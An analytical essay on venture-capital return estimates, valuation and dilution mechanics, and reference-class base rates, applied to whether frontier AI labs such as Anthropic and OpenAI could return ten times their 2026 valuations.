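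Korteweg and Sorensen estimated both beta, which is how strongly an investment moves with the stock market, and alpha, which is the return left over after allowing for that. Without a correction, alpha was between 5.2% and 7.9% a month. With it, alpha fell to between 3.3% and 3.5%, or around 40% a year without compounding. This is close to the 45% that Cochrane found when measuring returns from one round to the next. The two studies differ much more on beta, which was about 2.8 for Korteweg and Sorensen and 0.6 for Cochrane's round-to-round returns. If the higher figure is right, a fall in the stock market would tend to come with a much larger fall in the value of start-ups.

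Maréchal, Burguet and Mermoud made the most recent large estimate in *The New Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2023). They applied Cochrane's approach to nearly 120,000 observations from 2010 to 2022 and found an expected return of about 38% a year, an alpha of 32% and a beta of 1.37. Many valuations were missing, so they used machine learning to fill them in, with a median error below 4% in the log value. They could measure this error only for companies with known valuations. If companies that keep their valuations private are worse than they look on paper, the filled-in values will be too high, and the measured error won't reflect this.

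The newer study estimates company-specific volatility at 40%, less than half of Cochrane's 86%. If both figures are annual, the σ²/2 term adds about 8 percentage points a year to the log of the mean multiple in the newer study and 37 in Cochrane's. This difference in volatility matters more for forecasting a trillion-dollar company than the gap between 38% and 59% does, because high volatility makes enormous returns possible in a lognormal model.

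Estimates also vary widely by period. Korteweg and Sorensen's monthly alpha was about 1.6% in 1987–1993, 5.8% in the later 1990s and −2.7% in 2001–2005. Estimates can vary just as much between industries. In *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to sectors related to cybersecurity and estimated expected returns of 67% a year for artificial intelligence, 177% for blockchain and 10% for privacy. Much of the blockchain figure comes from the rise in cryptocurrency prices over those years, so it would be a poor guide to the next decade, and the artificial intelligence figure calls for similar caution.

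Venture fund returns provide a check on the returns reported for start-ups, because a fund eventually has to pay its backers in cash. In *Risk-Adjusting the Returns to Venture Capital*, Korteweg and Nagel (2013) found large abnormal returns on investments in start-ups but abnormal returns close to zero for the funds. Fees must explain some of the gap, but according to Korteweg's survey, it is unsettled whether they explain all of it, and differences in data and method are other possible causes. Even the corrected returns on start-ups may therefore be somewhat too high.

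### Prices that overstate value

Selection affects which prices get recorded, but the recorded prices can also be wrong. A post-money valuation applies the newest investors' price to every share, though in large private companies those investors often pay more because their shares carry special rights.

The payments company Square, for example, sold 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. It had about 388 million shares and options in all, so its post-money valuation was $6 billion. But Square promised the new investors at least $15.46 a share if it was sold, and stock worth at least $18.56 for each share if it listed. When it listed a year later at $9 a share, these investors received extra shares to make up the difference, but ordinary shareholders did not.

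In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) estimated what such rights are worth. They read the legal filings of 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and used option-pricing methods to value each class of share separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than 100% above. A company overvalued by 48% is worth about a third less than its reported price. Almost half of the 135 fell below $1 billion after the adjustment.

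In an earlier version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value in October 2014 at $2.2 billion. A reported valuation can also rise while the company loses value. They examined SpaceX, which raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches, by promising the new investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose by 36%, but they estimated that its fair value fell by 67%.

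Ignoring differences in share rights can make return multiples too high or too low. The multiple is too high if a database values an early investor's shares at the price of a later round, because that price includes rights the early shares lack. It is too low if the database follows an investment to an exit and treats every share as an ordinary one, because this leaves out the extra money that protected investors receive in bad outcomes. Cochrane's figures for returns to exit have mainly the second error, which he expected to be small. Figures based on successive funding rounds, including many paper gains, have the first error.

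Among the labs, the problem affects OpenAI more than Anthropic. Preferred shares normally convert to common shares when a company lists, and Anthropic's shares now trade daily, while OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation still comes from a funding round. Automatically deducting a third from that valuation would be a mistake, because Gornall and Strebulaev found overvaluation ranging from 5% to 250%, depending on the contracts. Adjusting OpenAI's valuation therefore requires knowing what its latest investors were promised.

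### Counting the AI developers that did not win

People ask how much OpenAI and Anthropic will be worth because both have already succeeded. Far fewer ask about Light Years Beyond, a Chinese company that set out in 2023 to build large language models and agreed within months to sell itself to the delivery company Meituan. An estimate of how often new AI developers become enormously valuable has to include companies like that too.

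There is no complete register of these companies, but a rough count can start with twenty prominent ones that started between 2015 and 2023 and set out to train their own general-purpose language models. Twelve began outside China: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Reka and MosaicML. The eight Chinese companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan, 01.AI and Light Years Beyond.

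Larger companies absorbed six of the twenty, wholly or in large part. Databricks bought MosaicML in 2023, the same year as the Meituan deal, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Larger companies absorbed the other three by hiring from them. In 2024 Microsoft announced that it was hiring two of Inflection's founders and many of its staff, and Adept and Character.AI announced similar moves by their founders to Amazon and Google. All three companies kept operating after these departures, so a database could easily list them as active.

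At least two more stopped competing to build the most capable models. Aleph Alpha shifted in 2024 to helping businesses and governments use AI, and Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, said in early 2025 that the company would stop training the largest models. Outright closures are hard to find among well-known developers, probably because other companies were willing to pay for their staff.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have passed a trillion dollars as AI developers in their own right. The success rate depends heavily on which other companies the sample includes.

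| Rule for inclusion | Companies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers already worth over $1 trillion | 2 | 100% |
| Started by the end of 2021 | 9 | 22% |
| Started outside China | 12 | 17% |
| All twenty | 20 | 10% |
| The twenty, plus four developers of other kinds of AI | 24 | 8% |
| The twenty, plus 180 obscure start-ups (hypothetical) | 200 | 1% |

The four additions are Element AI, which agreed in 2020 to sell itself to ServiceNow; Covariant, a robotics company whose founders went to Amazon in 2024; and Runway and Stability AI, best known for video and images. I added the last row because the list of twenty also has selection bias. A company had to raise money or release a notable model to become prominent, so a team that failed to find its first investor in 2019 isn't on the list. The 180 is only an illustration, because I don't know how many such teams there were.

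The definition of success also affects the measured success rate. SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion when it bought the company, so with a threshold of $100 billion, at least three of the twenty succeeded, or 15%. An early investor would use a much lower threshold. Databricks paid about $1.3 billion for MosaicML, far more than MosaicML had raised, so it counts as a successful investment even though it failed as an independent lab. Even requiring that a company started with venture money would exclude OpenAI, which began as a non-profit.

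With only two successes in twenty outcomes, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 32% if the outcomes were independent. They were not, because these companies competed for the same customers and researchers, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The count does rule out the high success rate suggested by looking only at the winners, but it can't distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 20%.

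### Correcting for failures that a company has already avoided

A success rate of 10%, or 1%, is relevant to a lab founded this year, and would have been relevant to Anthropic's first investors in 2021. It does not give the chance that Anthropic will do well from here.

Suppose that 65 out of 100 start-ups eventually fail, 60 of them in their first five years. A new start-up has a 65% chance of failing. Of the 40 companies that survive the first five years, five fail later, so a company that has survived that long has a 12.5% chance of failing. A forecaster who applied the 65% to it would be including the 60 early failures, which are no longer relevant. This mistake is the reverse of survivorship bias, and people who have just learned about survivorship bias may be especially likely to make it.

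In real data, the odds also change as companies mature, though less neatly. In Cochrane's sample, 17% of first-round investments ended in a listing, compared with 31% of fourth-round investments. In both groups, 9% ended in failure, which may partly reflect how poorly the database tracked failures. The expected return fell from 71% a year to 51%. Later investors had a better chance of a listing, but they paid more for their shares.

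This applies much more strongly to a lab worth over a trillion dollars. Someone who buys Anthropic shares now doesn't face the risk that it will never find a customer. The failure rate, like the multiples, has to come from companies that had already become very large.

Even then, some selection bias remains. Forecasters picked OpenAI and Anthropic after several years of extraordinary growth, and some of that growth was probably luck. Companies chosen for their past growth usually grow more slowly afterwards, even those that never come close to failing.

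## From a return multiple to the value of a company

Venture data record return multiples, but a forecast about a lab is usually about the value of the company. One formula connects the two:

return multiple = (value at exit ÷ post-money valuation at entry) × fraction of the stake kept

In each later round, the company sells new investors a fraction of itself equal to the money raised divided by the post-money valuation. If it sells fractions f₁, f₂ and f₃ in three later rounds, the earlier investor keeps (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃) of the original stake.

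Suppose Harrow, the maker of dental appointment software, turns down the $100 million offer and keeps growing. Its first investor paid $1 million, and the company then raises three more rounds of funding.

| Round | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Sold in the round | First investor's share | Value of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | $5 million | 20% | 20% | $1 million |
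| Second | $6 million | $30 million | 20% | 16% | $4.8 million |
| Third | $15 million | $150 million | 10% | 14.4% | $21.6 million |
| Fourth | $60 million | $600 million | 10% | 13% | $77.8 million |

The company's value has grown 120-fold. The first investor has kept 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 64.8%, of the original stake, so their return multiple is 77.8x. The multiple is 20 × 0.81, or 16.2x, for someone who bought in the second round and 3.6x for someone who bought in the third.

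The multiple also equals the final share price divided by the initial share price. Harrow's share price rose from $0.50 to $38.88. Anyone who knows both prices doesn't need the formula, but outsiders often know only a private company's valuation.

To convert a return multiple into growth in the company's value, a forecaster divides the multiple by the fraction of the original stake that the investor kept after dilution. For an investor diluted as much as Harrow's first investor, a 10x return requires the company's value to grow 15.4-fold. A forecaster who ignores dilution will therefore underestimate the company's value.

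### What investors paid for the labs

The valuations in the table come from funding rounds unless otherwise noted. The fourth column stops at Anthropic's listing price and OpenAI's latest round, and the last two columns are not adjusted for dilution.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Growth to November 2026 | Value needed for 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 24x | $615 billion |
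| Anthropic | September 2025 | $183 billion | 8.2x | $1.8 trillion |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $380 billion | 3.9x | $3.8 trillion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $965 billion | 1.6x | $9.7 trillion |
| Anthropic | November 2026 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | 1x | $15 trillion |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $300 billion | 4.2x | $3 trillion |
| OpenAI | October 2025 (staff share sale) | $500 billion | 2.5x | $5 trillion |
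| OpenAI | March 2026 | $852 billion | 1.5x | $8.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 1x | $12.5 trillion |

Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation, $30 billion at $380 billion and $65 billion at $965 billion. It sold about 7%, 8% and 7% of the company in those rounds, and about 8% more at the listing. An investor from March 2025 therefore kept at most 74% of the original stake, so a 24x rise in the company's value became a return of about 18x. New shares for staff may have reduced the stake further.

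That is an enormous return in 20 months on a company already worth $61.5 billion. A forecaster who had ruled out 10x at that size would have been wrong about Anthropic.

Other valuations circulated but never became the price of a large deal. In July 2026, sales of existing shares between investors implied valuations of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). Almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares, so a few eager buyers could have set that price. Investors expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion over the summer, but it listed at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

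### Why reports of the same offering disagreed

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic filed a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) valued the company at up to $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) valued it at about $1.4 trillion. Both figures use the top price of $78, so they differ only because they count different numbers of shares.

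| Shares counted | Number | Value at $78 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering | 13.09 billion | $1.02 trillion |
| The same, plus staff options and stock units | 15.93 billion | $1.24 trillion |
| Fully diluted | About 18 billion | $1.4 trillion |

The first two counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), which added up the figures in the filing. The largest item they leave out is a set of convertible notes, which are loans that Amazon can exchange for shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found from the final prospectus that about 1.55 billion shares from these notes had yet to be issued after the offering. The full count also includes shares that Anthropic owes under a donation-matching programme and some held back from acquisitions. At the final price of $83, Anthropic was worth $1.10 trillion on the narrow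 count and $1.51 trillion on the full count.

According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), headlines based on the same filing valued the company at anywhere from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The lowest figure is the narrow share count multiplied by $74, the middle of the price range. A single page can also mix share counts. On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed 7.58 billion shares at $96 beside a market value of $1.27 trillion, which would require about 13.2 billion shares at that price.

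Both main share counts are valid, but they suit different comparisons. Financial sites usually value listed companies by their outstanding shares, so $1.10 trillion is the better figure to compare with Apple's. Private valuations usually include options, so the full count is better for comparisons with earlier funding rounds. Comparing the $1.02 trillion with May's $965 billion would suggest that Anthropic had gained 6% in value, but if the May figure was fully diluted, the comparable gain was about 45%.

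### The same company at different prices

Amazon's notes convert at about $3.37 a share. Anthropic's shares reached $121.04 on 3 December, which gives Amazon a multiple of 36x. NVIDIA paid $83 a share in the private sale at the listing, so its multiple on the same day was 1.5x.

From then on, the two companies' holdings rise and fall together. For either to grow another tenfold, the share price has to reach about $1,210, and Amazon's low purchase price doesn't make that more likely. The same would be true of an investor who bought when a lab was worth $3 billion, kept 60% of the stake and had a 300x return when the lab reached $1.5 trillion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the University of Michigan turned an early $20 million investment in OpenAI into $2 billion. That 100x return reflects the price the university paid, and someone who buys OpenAI shares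 today gets none of it.

Past multiples still give some indirect information about a company's future. A company that has grown 300-fold has probably found customers and hired good staff. But the current share price already reflects whatever other investors know about that.

For a buyer at today's prices, the plausible returns look more like those on ordinary shares than those on start-ups. In October, when people expected a $2 trillion listing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated ten-year returns in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* under two assumptions about Anthropic's 2027 revenue. Both cases assumed that revenue would then grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If 2027 revenue was about $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. If it was about $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9%.

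The best of these returns is 3.7x over the decade. If the outcome were the same but the investor bought in at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, the return would be about three percentage points a year higher. That would raise the best case to around 4.9x, still well short of 10x.

### The ceiling

With no further dilution, a buyer at a $1.5 trillion listing would need Anthropic to reach $15 trillion for a 10x return and $150 trillion for a 100x return. Matching Apple's $5.1 trillion would return only 3.4x. All the world's listed companies are together worth very roughly $150 trillion today. Even at 25 times annual profit, a company worth that much would need to earn $6 trillion a year, while gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is around $120 trillion.

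Dilution raises the required values. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a note from the data company PitchBook, cites OpenAI's projection that it will burn $63 billion in cash in 2027. Raising that much by issuing shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation would mean selling about 5% of the company. After four such years at the same valuation, an existing investor would have 82% of their original stake, so a 10x return would require OpenAI to be worth $15.2 trillion instead of $12.5 trillion.

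A limit on how much a company can be worth matters little for an ordinary start-up, because a company worth $10 million can grow 1.5 million-fold before it reaches $15 trillion. A lab already worth $1.5 trillion reaches that value after growing tenfold. A power law fitted to start-ups has no upper limit, so applying it to a lab assigns probability to outcomes that may be impossible.

The effect on the average return is easy to calculate. The mean of a distribution of returns equals the area under its survival function, S(x). A ceiling at a multiple of c removes the area beyond c. For a power law, that leaves

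mean = m + (m ÷ (α − 2)) × (1 − (m ÷ c)^(α − 2))

The next table uses a ceiling of $15 trillion, leaves out dilution and keeps m at 0.35, as in the Moonfire curve. The lowest α, 1.88, is the Reaction Wheel estimate from Correlation's data.

| Valuation at entry | Highest possible multiple | Mean, α = 1.88 | Mean, α = 2.05 | Mean, α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no ceiling | None | Infinite | 7.35x | 2.1x |
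| $10 million | 1.5 million | 15.7x | 4.1x | 2.0x |
| $15 billion | 1,000x | 5.0x | 2.6x | 1.7x |
| $150 billion | 100x | 3.2x | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| $1.5 trillion | 10x | 1.8x | 1.4x | 1.2x |

With α = 2.05, the average return falls from 7.35x to 1.4x when the largest gains are out of reach. The exact value of α also matters much less for a lab than for a start-up, because the curves differ mostly in the returns that the ceiling rules out. The averages in the bottom row are not forecasts for Anthropic, because the curve describes start-ups, about two thirds of which lose money.

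The 1.4x is slightly too high because the calculation counts every case where the curve would have gone above 10x as a full 10x. Deleting those cases and rescaling the rest gives 1.2x. But nobody knows where the ceiling is, and moving it from $15 trillion to $50 trillion raises the 1.4x to about 1.8x.

The value of the world's largest company is a poor guide to how much a company could ever be worth, because that record keeps rising. Apple became the first company to pass $1 trillion in 2018, as ABC News notes, and its value has since grown by about 22% a year. If the record kept rising at that rate, it would pass $15 trillion in less than six years. But it has risen much faster than the world economy, which can't continue indefinitely. A 10x return from $1.5 trillion, which implies a value of $15 trillion, would be extraordinary but is not obviously impossible. A 100x return implies $150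 trillion, and the case for it needs more support than this trend.

### How much growth would raise the ceiling

The usual reply is that transformative AI would enlarge the economy, so today's totals are the wrong limit. In its listing material, Anthropic wrote that AI could, "if managed well", "greatly increase economic growth rates". It gave no figure there, and a company selling shares has an obvious reason to write that, but the argument is sound, if incomplete. A company's value is its share of the world stock market multiplied by that market's size, so the growth needed to reach a given value depends on how large a share one company could plausibly have.

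Apple's share is about 3.4%. The table assumes that the stock market grows in line with the world economy and leaves out inflation.

| Value of the lab | Its share of the world stock market | Growth needed over 10 years | Growth needed over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 trillion | 3.4% | 11% a year | 5.5% a year |
| $15 trillion | 10% | None | None |
| $150 trillion | 3.4% | 40% a year | 18% a year |
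| $150 trillion | 10% | 26% a year | 12% a year |
| $150 trillion | 30% | 13% a year | 6% a year |

The world economy has grown by around 3% a year in recent decades, and at that rate it takes about 78 years to grow tenfold. Growing tenfold in ten years would require 26% a year, with output doubling every three years. A lab could reach $150 trillion with less economic growth by taking 30% of the market, but that would be about nine times Apple's share.

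Fast growth would not raise today's share prices by the same proportion. Interest rates would probably rise too, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits. The gains from growth could also go mostly to other companies or to customers, which would raise the ceiling without bringing the lab any closer to it.

Even so, a small chance of such growth can account for most of the expected multiple. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the economy grows tenfold and, if it does, a 20% chance that a particular lab ends up with a tenth of the stock market. That gives a 2% chance of 100x, which adds 2x to the expected multiple, more than any of the averages for a $1.5 trillion company under the $15 trillion ceiling. The forecaster can't estimate either probability from venture returns, because none of the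 start-ups in the data operated in an economy that doubled every three years.

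## Which past companies resemble a frontier AI lab

Anthropic took venture money, raised more than $100 million in its first funding round, stayed private for over five years and then joined the world's largest listed companies. It also spends enormous sums on computing power during an investment boom. Each of these facts puts it in a different group of past companies, and the groups had very different results. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. More data would not solve it, because even a perfect count within every group would not show which group to use.

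The easiest way to compare the groups is by how often investors who bought at that stage made 10x. For a lab, that means investors who buy at roughly today's price.

### Start-ups

The largest group is all venture deals, about 4% of which returned 10x or more in Correlation's data. *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions*, by PitchBook analyst Kyle Stanford (2026), gives newer figures based only on money that investors received. In the San Francisco Bay Area, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, 4.6% of seed investments returned at least 10x. The rate was 7.6% in New York and about 2% in the mid-Atlantic states outside New York, so location alone can more than triple the base rate. Some of that variation is noise, since the mid-Atlantic percentages are consistent with a sample of 149 investments, of which only three returned at least 10x.

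Most start-ups begin with far less money than a lab needs, so companies that raised very large first rounds may be a better comparison. Pipeline Road's *Billion-Dollar Seeds Rarely Deliver Venture Returns, Data Shows* (2026) summarizes data from the venture firm Bison Ventures, which counted every publicly known first round of $100 million or more over 15 years and found about 200. Only 20% of the companies had reached an exit, and only a few, roughly 1% of the whole set, had returned 10x or more to first-round investors.

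The 1% counts unfinished cases as failures. If two of the 200 companies made 10x, the success rate among the 40 or so that had finished was 5%. Using 1% assumes that none of the other 160 will succeed, while using 5% assumes that they will do as well as the companies that finished first. Many of the 160 are probably young, because funding rounds of $100 million or more were very rare until recently (Garfinkle, 2026, *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*). Discovery Loop, an AI company that the former Google scientist Jeff Dean co-founded in August 2026, had raised $1.2 billion by December (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). It would lower the success rate in a count like Bison's until it exited, however well it was doing.

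How unfinished cases are counted also matters in much larger samples. *VC Returns by Series* (Stanfill, 2021) shows what happened to 36,897 companies after their first round. Of these, 6,527 had closed, and another 6,532 had neither raised more money nor exited. Counting the second group as failures raises the failure rate from 18% to 35%. PitchBook later switched to finished cases only, which Stanfill acknowledges may miss some failures. Including only companies that raised their first round at least ten years ago would be fairer, but hardly any of Bison's 200 would qualify.

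OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have final outcomes in Bison's data. Pipeline Road expected them to roughly double the number of big winners, which would raise the rate from 1% to about 2%. Using the higher rate to forecast OpenAI's or Anthropic's success would be circular, because their own success would be half the evidence for it.

Even the winners in this group earned lower multiples than the most famous early investors, because they paid more for their shares. OpenAI's first-round investors stood to make 30x to 40x at the listing valuations people expected in July. Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each made more than 300x on Google, and First Round Capital made nearly 5,000x on Uber.

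### Companies that were already large

A lab's new shareholders are more like people who bought into mature companies. Strebulaev, who helped to estimate the fair value of highly priced private companies, has also collected the exits of American unicorns (private companies worth $1 billion or more). In the figures published by SaaStr, a site for software founders, 33 of 545 unicorns (6%) were worth at least $10 billion at exit, ten times the value at which they became unicorns. The 6% is rough, because the published groups include no exits between $3 billion and $10 billion, although Peloton, for example, listed at about $8 billion. An earlier version of the count, in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Unicorns Behavior in the MarketPlace* (2022), gives a median exit value of $1.6 billion.

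Unicorns are also much smaller than the labs. Stanford, Zheng and Hu (2026), in *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, counted 857 unicorns at the end of 2025 and estimated that the ten largest made up 51.8% of their combined value. The other 847 were worth about $2.5 billion each on average, and Anthropic listed at 600 times that. Average returns also fall as companies mature. In the Bay Area, seed investments returned 31.2% a year, while investments in the fourth major round or later returned 9.6% a year, which compounds to about 2.5x over a decade.

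The largest listed companies are the closest in size to a frontier AI lab. Dimensional's *Think Twice About Chasing the Biggest Stocks* (2026) followed companies that joined the ten largest in the United States between 1927 and 2025. They beat the market by an average of 27 percentage points a year in the three years before joining, then trailed it by more than 1.5 points a year over the next five. Dimensional sells investment funds that spread money across many companies, so the result suits its business, but one would also expect this result when investors buy companies after a run of good luck.

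Novel Investor's *When Size Falls Short* describes a different test, by Arizona State University finance professor Bessembinder, that gave a similar result. An investor who moved all their money into the largest company in the S&P 500 each year from 1971 to 2025 would have earned 7.71% a year, compared with 11.30% for the whole index. That would have turned $1 into about $59, compared with about $361 in the index. But the biggest companies did better than the index from 2014 onwards, so a forecaster who used only the last decade would reach the opposite conclusion.

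Neither source gives the share of these companies that returned 10x, but a simple model can stand in for it. If a very large company has an expected return of 10% a year, a volatility of 30% and lognormal returns, its chance of returning 10x within ten years is about 3%. That chance falls below 1% if volatility is 20% and rises to about 4.5% if it is 40%. A very large company can return 10x over a longer period. For example, Apple was already among the ten largest American companies at the end of 2009, when it was worth about $190 billion, and its value has since grown about 27-fold.

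### How few listed companies produce the gains

Listed companies have a much more complete record than start-ups, and their returns are also very uneven. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) covers 29,081 American companies from 1926 to 2025. It measures net wealth creation, the amount shareholders gained beyond what they would have earned on Treasury bills. The total was $91 trillion, and 46 companies account for half of it. The median stock lost 6.9% over its whole time on the market.

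The study also found that 1,082 companies, or 3.7%, account for all of the net wealth creation. Another 10,802 companies beat Treasury bills, but their gains only offset the $10.7 trillion that shareholders lost at the remaining 17,197. The top 1,082 produced about 90% of the total gains before losses are subtracted.

Concentration has increased. Between 1926 and 2016, 89 companies produced half of the net gains. From 2017 to 2025, it took only 13 companies to produce half of $48 trillion. The pattern is not peculiar to the United States. In a global study for 1991 to 2020, the top 2.4% of companies accounted for all net wealth creation, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*

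These figures show that a few companies will probably produce most of the dollar gains from AI too, but they are weak evidence about the return on a company that is already huge. A $3 trillion company that rises by 10% adds as many dollars as 300 companies worth $1 billion each that double in value. Large companies can therefore dominate the list without unusually high percentage returns.

Bessembinder's data also show why a forecast needs a deadline. The thirty stocks with the highest total returns earned a median of only 13% a year, but they had been listed for an average of 94 years. At 13% a year, a company takes about 19 years to return 10x. Claiming that Anthropic will "eventually" return 10x is therefore much less remarkable than claiming that it will do so by 2031.

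### Leaders of earlier investment booms

The railway and telecoms booms resemble the AI boom because companies spent huge sums on equipment before they knew how much customers would pay to use it. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850, even though the railways were useful and carried more and more passengers.

A rough count for telecoms can start with eight leading companies of early 2000: Cisco, Nortel, Lucent, JDS Uniphase, WorldCom, Qwest, Global Crossing and Level 3. Nortel, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Cisco did far better than most of the others, yet its share price didn't regain its March 2000 peak until December 2025. None of the eight has reached ten times its dot-com-era peak value.

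This count is unfair to the telecoms companies because it starts at the top of the market, which investors could identify only afterwards. Someone who bought Cisco in early 1995 had made more than 30 times their money by March 2000. The comparison would help a forecaster only if they already knew whether the labs in 2026 are more like Cisco in 1995 or in 2000, which is most of what they are trying to find out.

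An industry can also spend heavily on equipment and still do well over the long run. Bessembinder's *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets 1926 to 2019* found that telecom and energy companies accounted for a larger share of the wealth created than of the number of companies.

### The base rates compared

The table adds companies that have been worth $1 trillion or more, the group that matches the two labs most closely on size.

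| Reference class | Sample | Outcome measured | Base rate | Main mismatch with a lab today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All venture deals | More than 21,000 financings | 10x or more for the investor | 4% | Most of the companies were tiny by comparison |
| First round of $100 million or more | About 200 companies | 10x or more for first-round investors | 1% (5% of finished cases) | Investors bought at the very start, and most cases are unfinished |
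| Late-stage private companies | 545 exits of American unicorns | Worth $10 billion or more at exit | 6% | Most were worth a few billion dollars |
| Largest listed companies | 50 to 58 companies after joining the US top ten | Return compared with the market | About 3% for 10x in ten years (modelled) | Most were older and grew more slowly |
| Companies worth $1 trillion | A few dozen at most | Worth $10 trillion | 0% | Few have had ten years to grow |
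| Telecoms leaders of 2000 | 8 companies | Ten times peak value | 0% | The count starts at a peak chosen with hindsight |

The two figures measure slightly different outcomes. The unicorn figure measures growth in the company's value, so investors' returns would be lower after dilution. Only the modelled figure has a ten-year deadline.

### How to choose between them

The right reference class depends on when the investor buys as well as on what the company does. The top two rows don't fit someone who buys Anthropic shares today, because the companies in them don't match Anthropic's current size and stage. For an investor in Discovery Loop's seed round, the group with large first rounds is probably the best of the six.

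Strict matching soon leaves too few cases. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrowing a class usually makes its statistics less reliable. No company has gone from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, but nearly all the companies worth $1 trillion got there after 2018. The 1 ÷ (N + 2) rule for classes with no successes would give about 4.5% if there were 20 such companies and 2.4% if there were 40, so the estimate depends more on the number of companies than on anything they did. Bison's finished cases are also few, and two successes out of 40 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 17%.

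A forecaster who has seen all six rates can defend anything from 0% to 6% by picking the class that gives the answer they want. The best protection is to write down the class, the entry price, the deadline and the definition of success before looking up the results. This only partly works for the labs, because forecasters already know how fast the labs have grown, which affects which comparisons seem natural.

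It helps if the reason for narrowing a reference class comes from earlier evidence. The investment memo *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?* (Gee, 2026) gives an example from Flyvbjerg's records of large projects. Solar and wind farms, which builders assemble from many identical parts, stay closer to their budgets and schedules than one-off projects such as nuclear plants and the Olympics. Gee places data centres nearer to the solar and wind farms, although their cost pushes them towards the one-off projects. People can disagree with that judgement, but the distinction between the two groups was in the data before anyone applied it to AI.

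Averaging over several classes avoids staking everything on one choice. With the 1% figure for large first rounds, the simple average of the six rates is

(4% + 1% + 6% + 3% + 0% + 0%) ÷ 6 = 2.3%

A forecaster who had relied only on unicorns would cut their estimate from 6% to 2.3%. Someone who had relied on trillion-dollar companies would raise theirs from 0% to 2.3%. No later evidence could raise an estimate of 0%, but evidence five times as common among winners as among other companies would raise an estimate of 2.3% to about 11%.

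Equal weights are hard to defend, since some classes fit much better than others. Putting half the weight on the largest listed companies and a quarter each on unicorns and telecoms leaders gives 3%, which happens to be close to the equal-weight average. Adding a class for technologies that transform the whole economy would change the result much more. If this class gets 5% of the weight and a 50% chance of 10x, and the other six share the rest equally, the average doubles to 4.7%. More than half of that comes from a class with no counted cases. Averaging makes this assumption visible but doesn't help determine whether 5% is the right weight.

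### When evidence about the company should win

In a May 2026 study, Knicker and colleagues could not distinguish the best real venture portfolios from the best random ones. Even the top-ranked investors did no better than the luckiest of an equal number of random portfolios would have done. Real and random portfolios differed only at the bottom, where the share with no company that raised money again was about two percentage points lower for real portfolios. These results might seem to rule out any departure from the base rate.

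Evidence about a single company could still be useful despite that result. The study tests investors' choices, and investors can choose badly even when useful evidence exists. The random portfolios also contained only companies that some venture investor had already backed, so they benefit from investors rejecting thousands of weaker applicants. A fund that moved into AI early gets no credit for that decision, because its random counterpart contains the same mix of years and industries. The data stop at the third major funding round, well before a company has a sales record comparable to Anthropic's today. Knicker and colleagues warn against concluding that individual managers lack skill.

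Other research suggests that evidence about individual start-ups can improve predictions considerably. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested how well investors and language models could pick founders who went on to succeed. Overall, 1.9% of founders succeeded, compared with about 5.5% of those picked by top-tier venture firms (2.9 times the overall rate) and over 11% of those picked by the model DeepSeek-V3 (more than six times). *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (2025) reports a system whose picks succeeded more than nine times as often as the baseline and included about a third of the successful companies.

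Both results probably overstate what a forecaster could do in advance. Firms often become known as top-tier because they backed past winners, and language models may have learned from text written after some of those founders became famous. The evidence justified a large move away from the 1.9% base rate, but even a sixfold improvement means that almost nine picks in ten fail.

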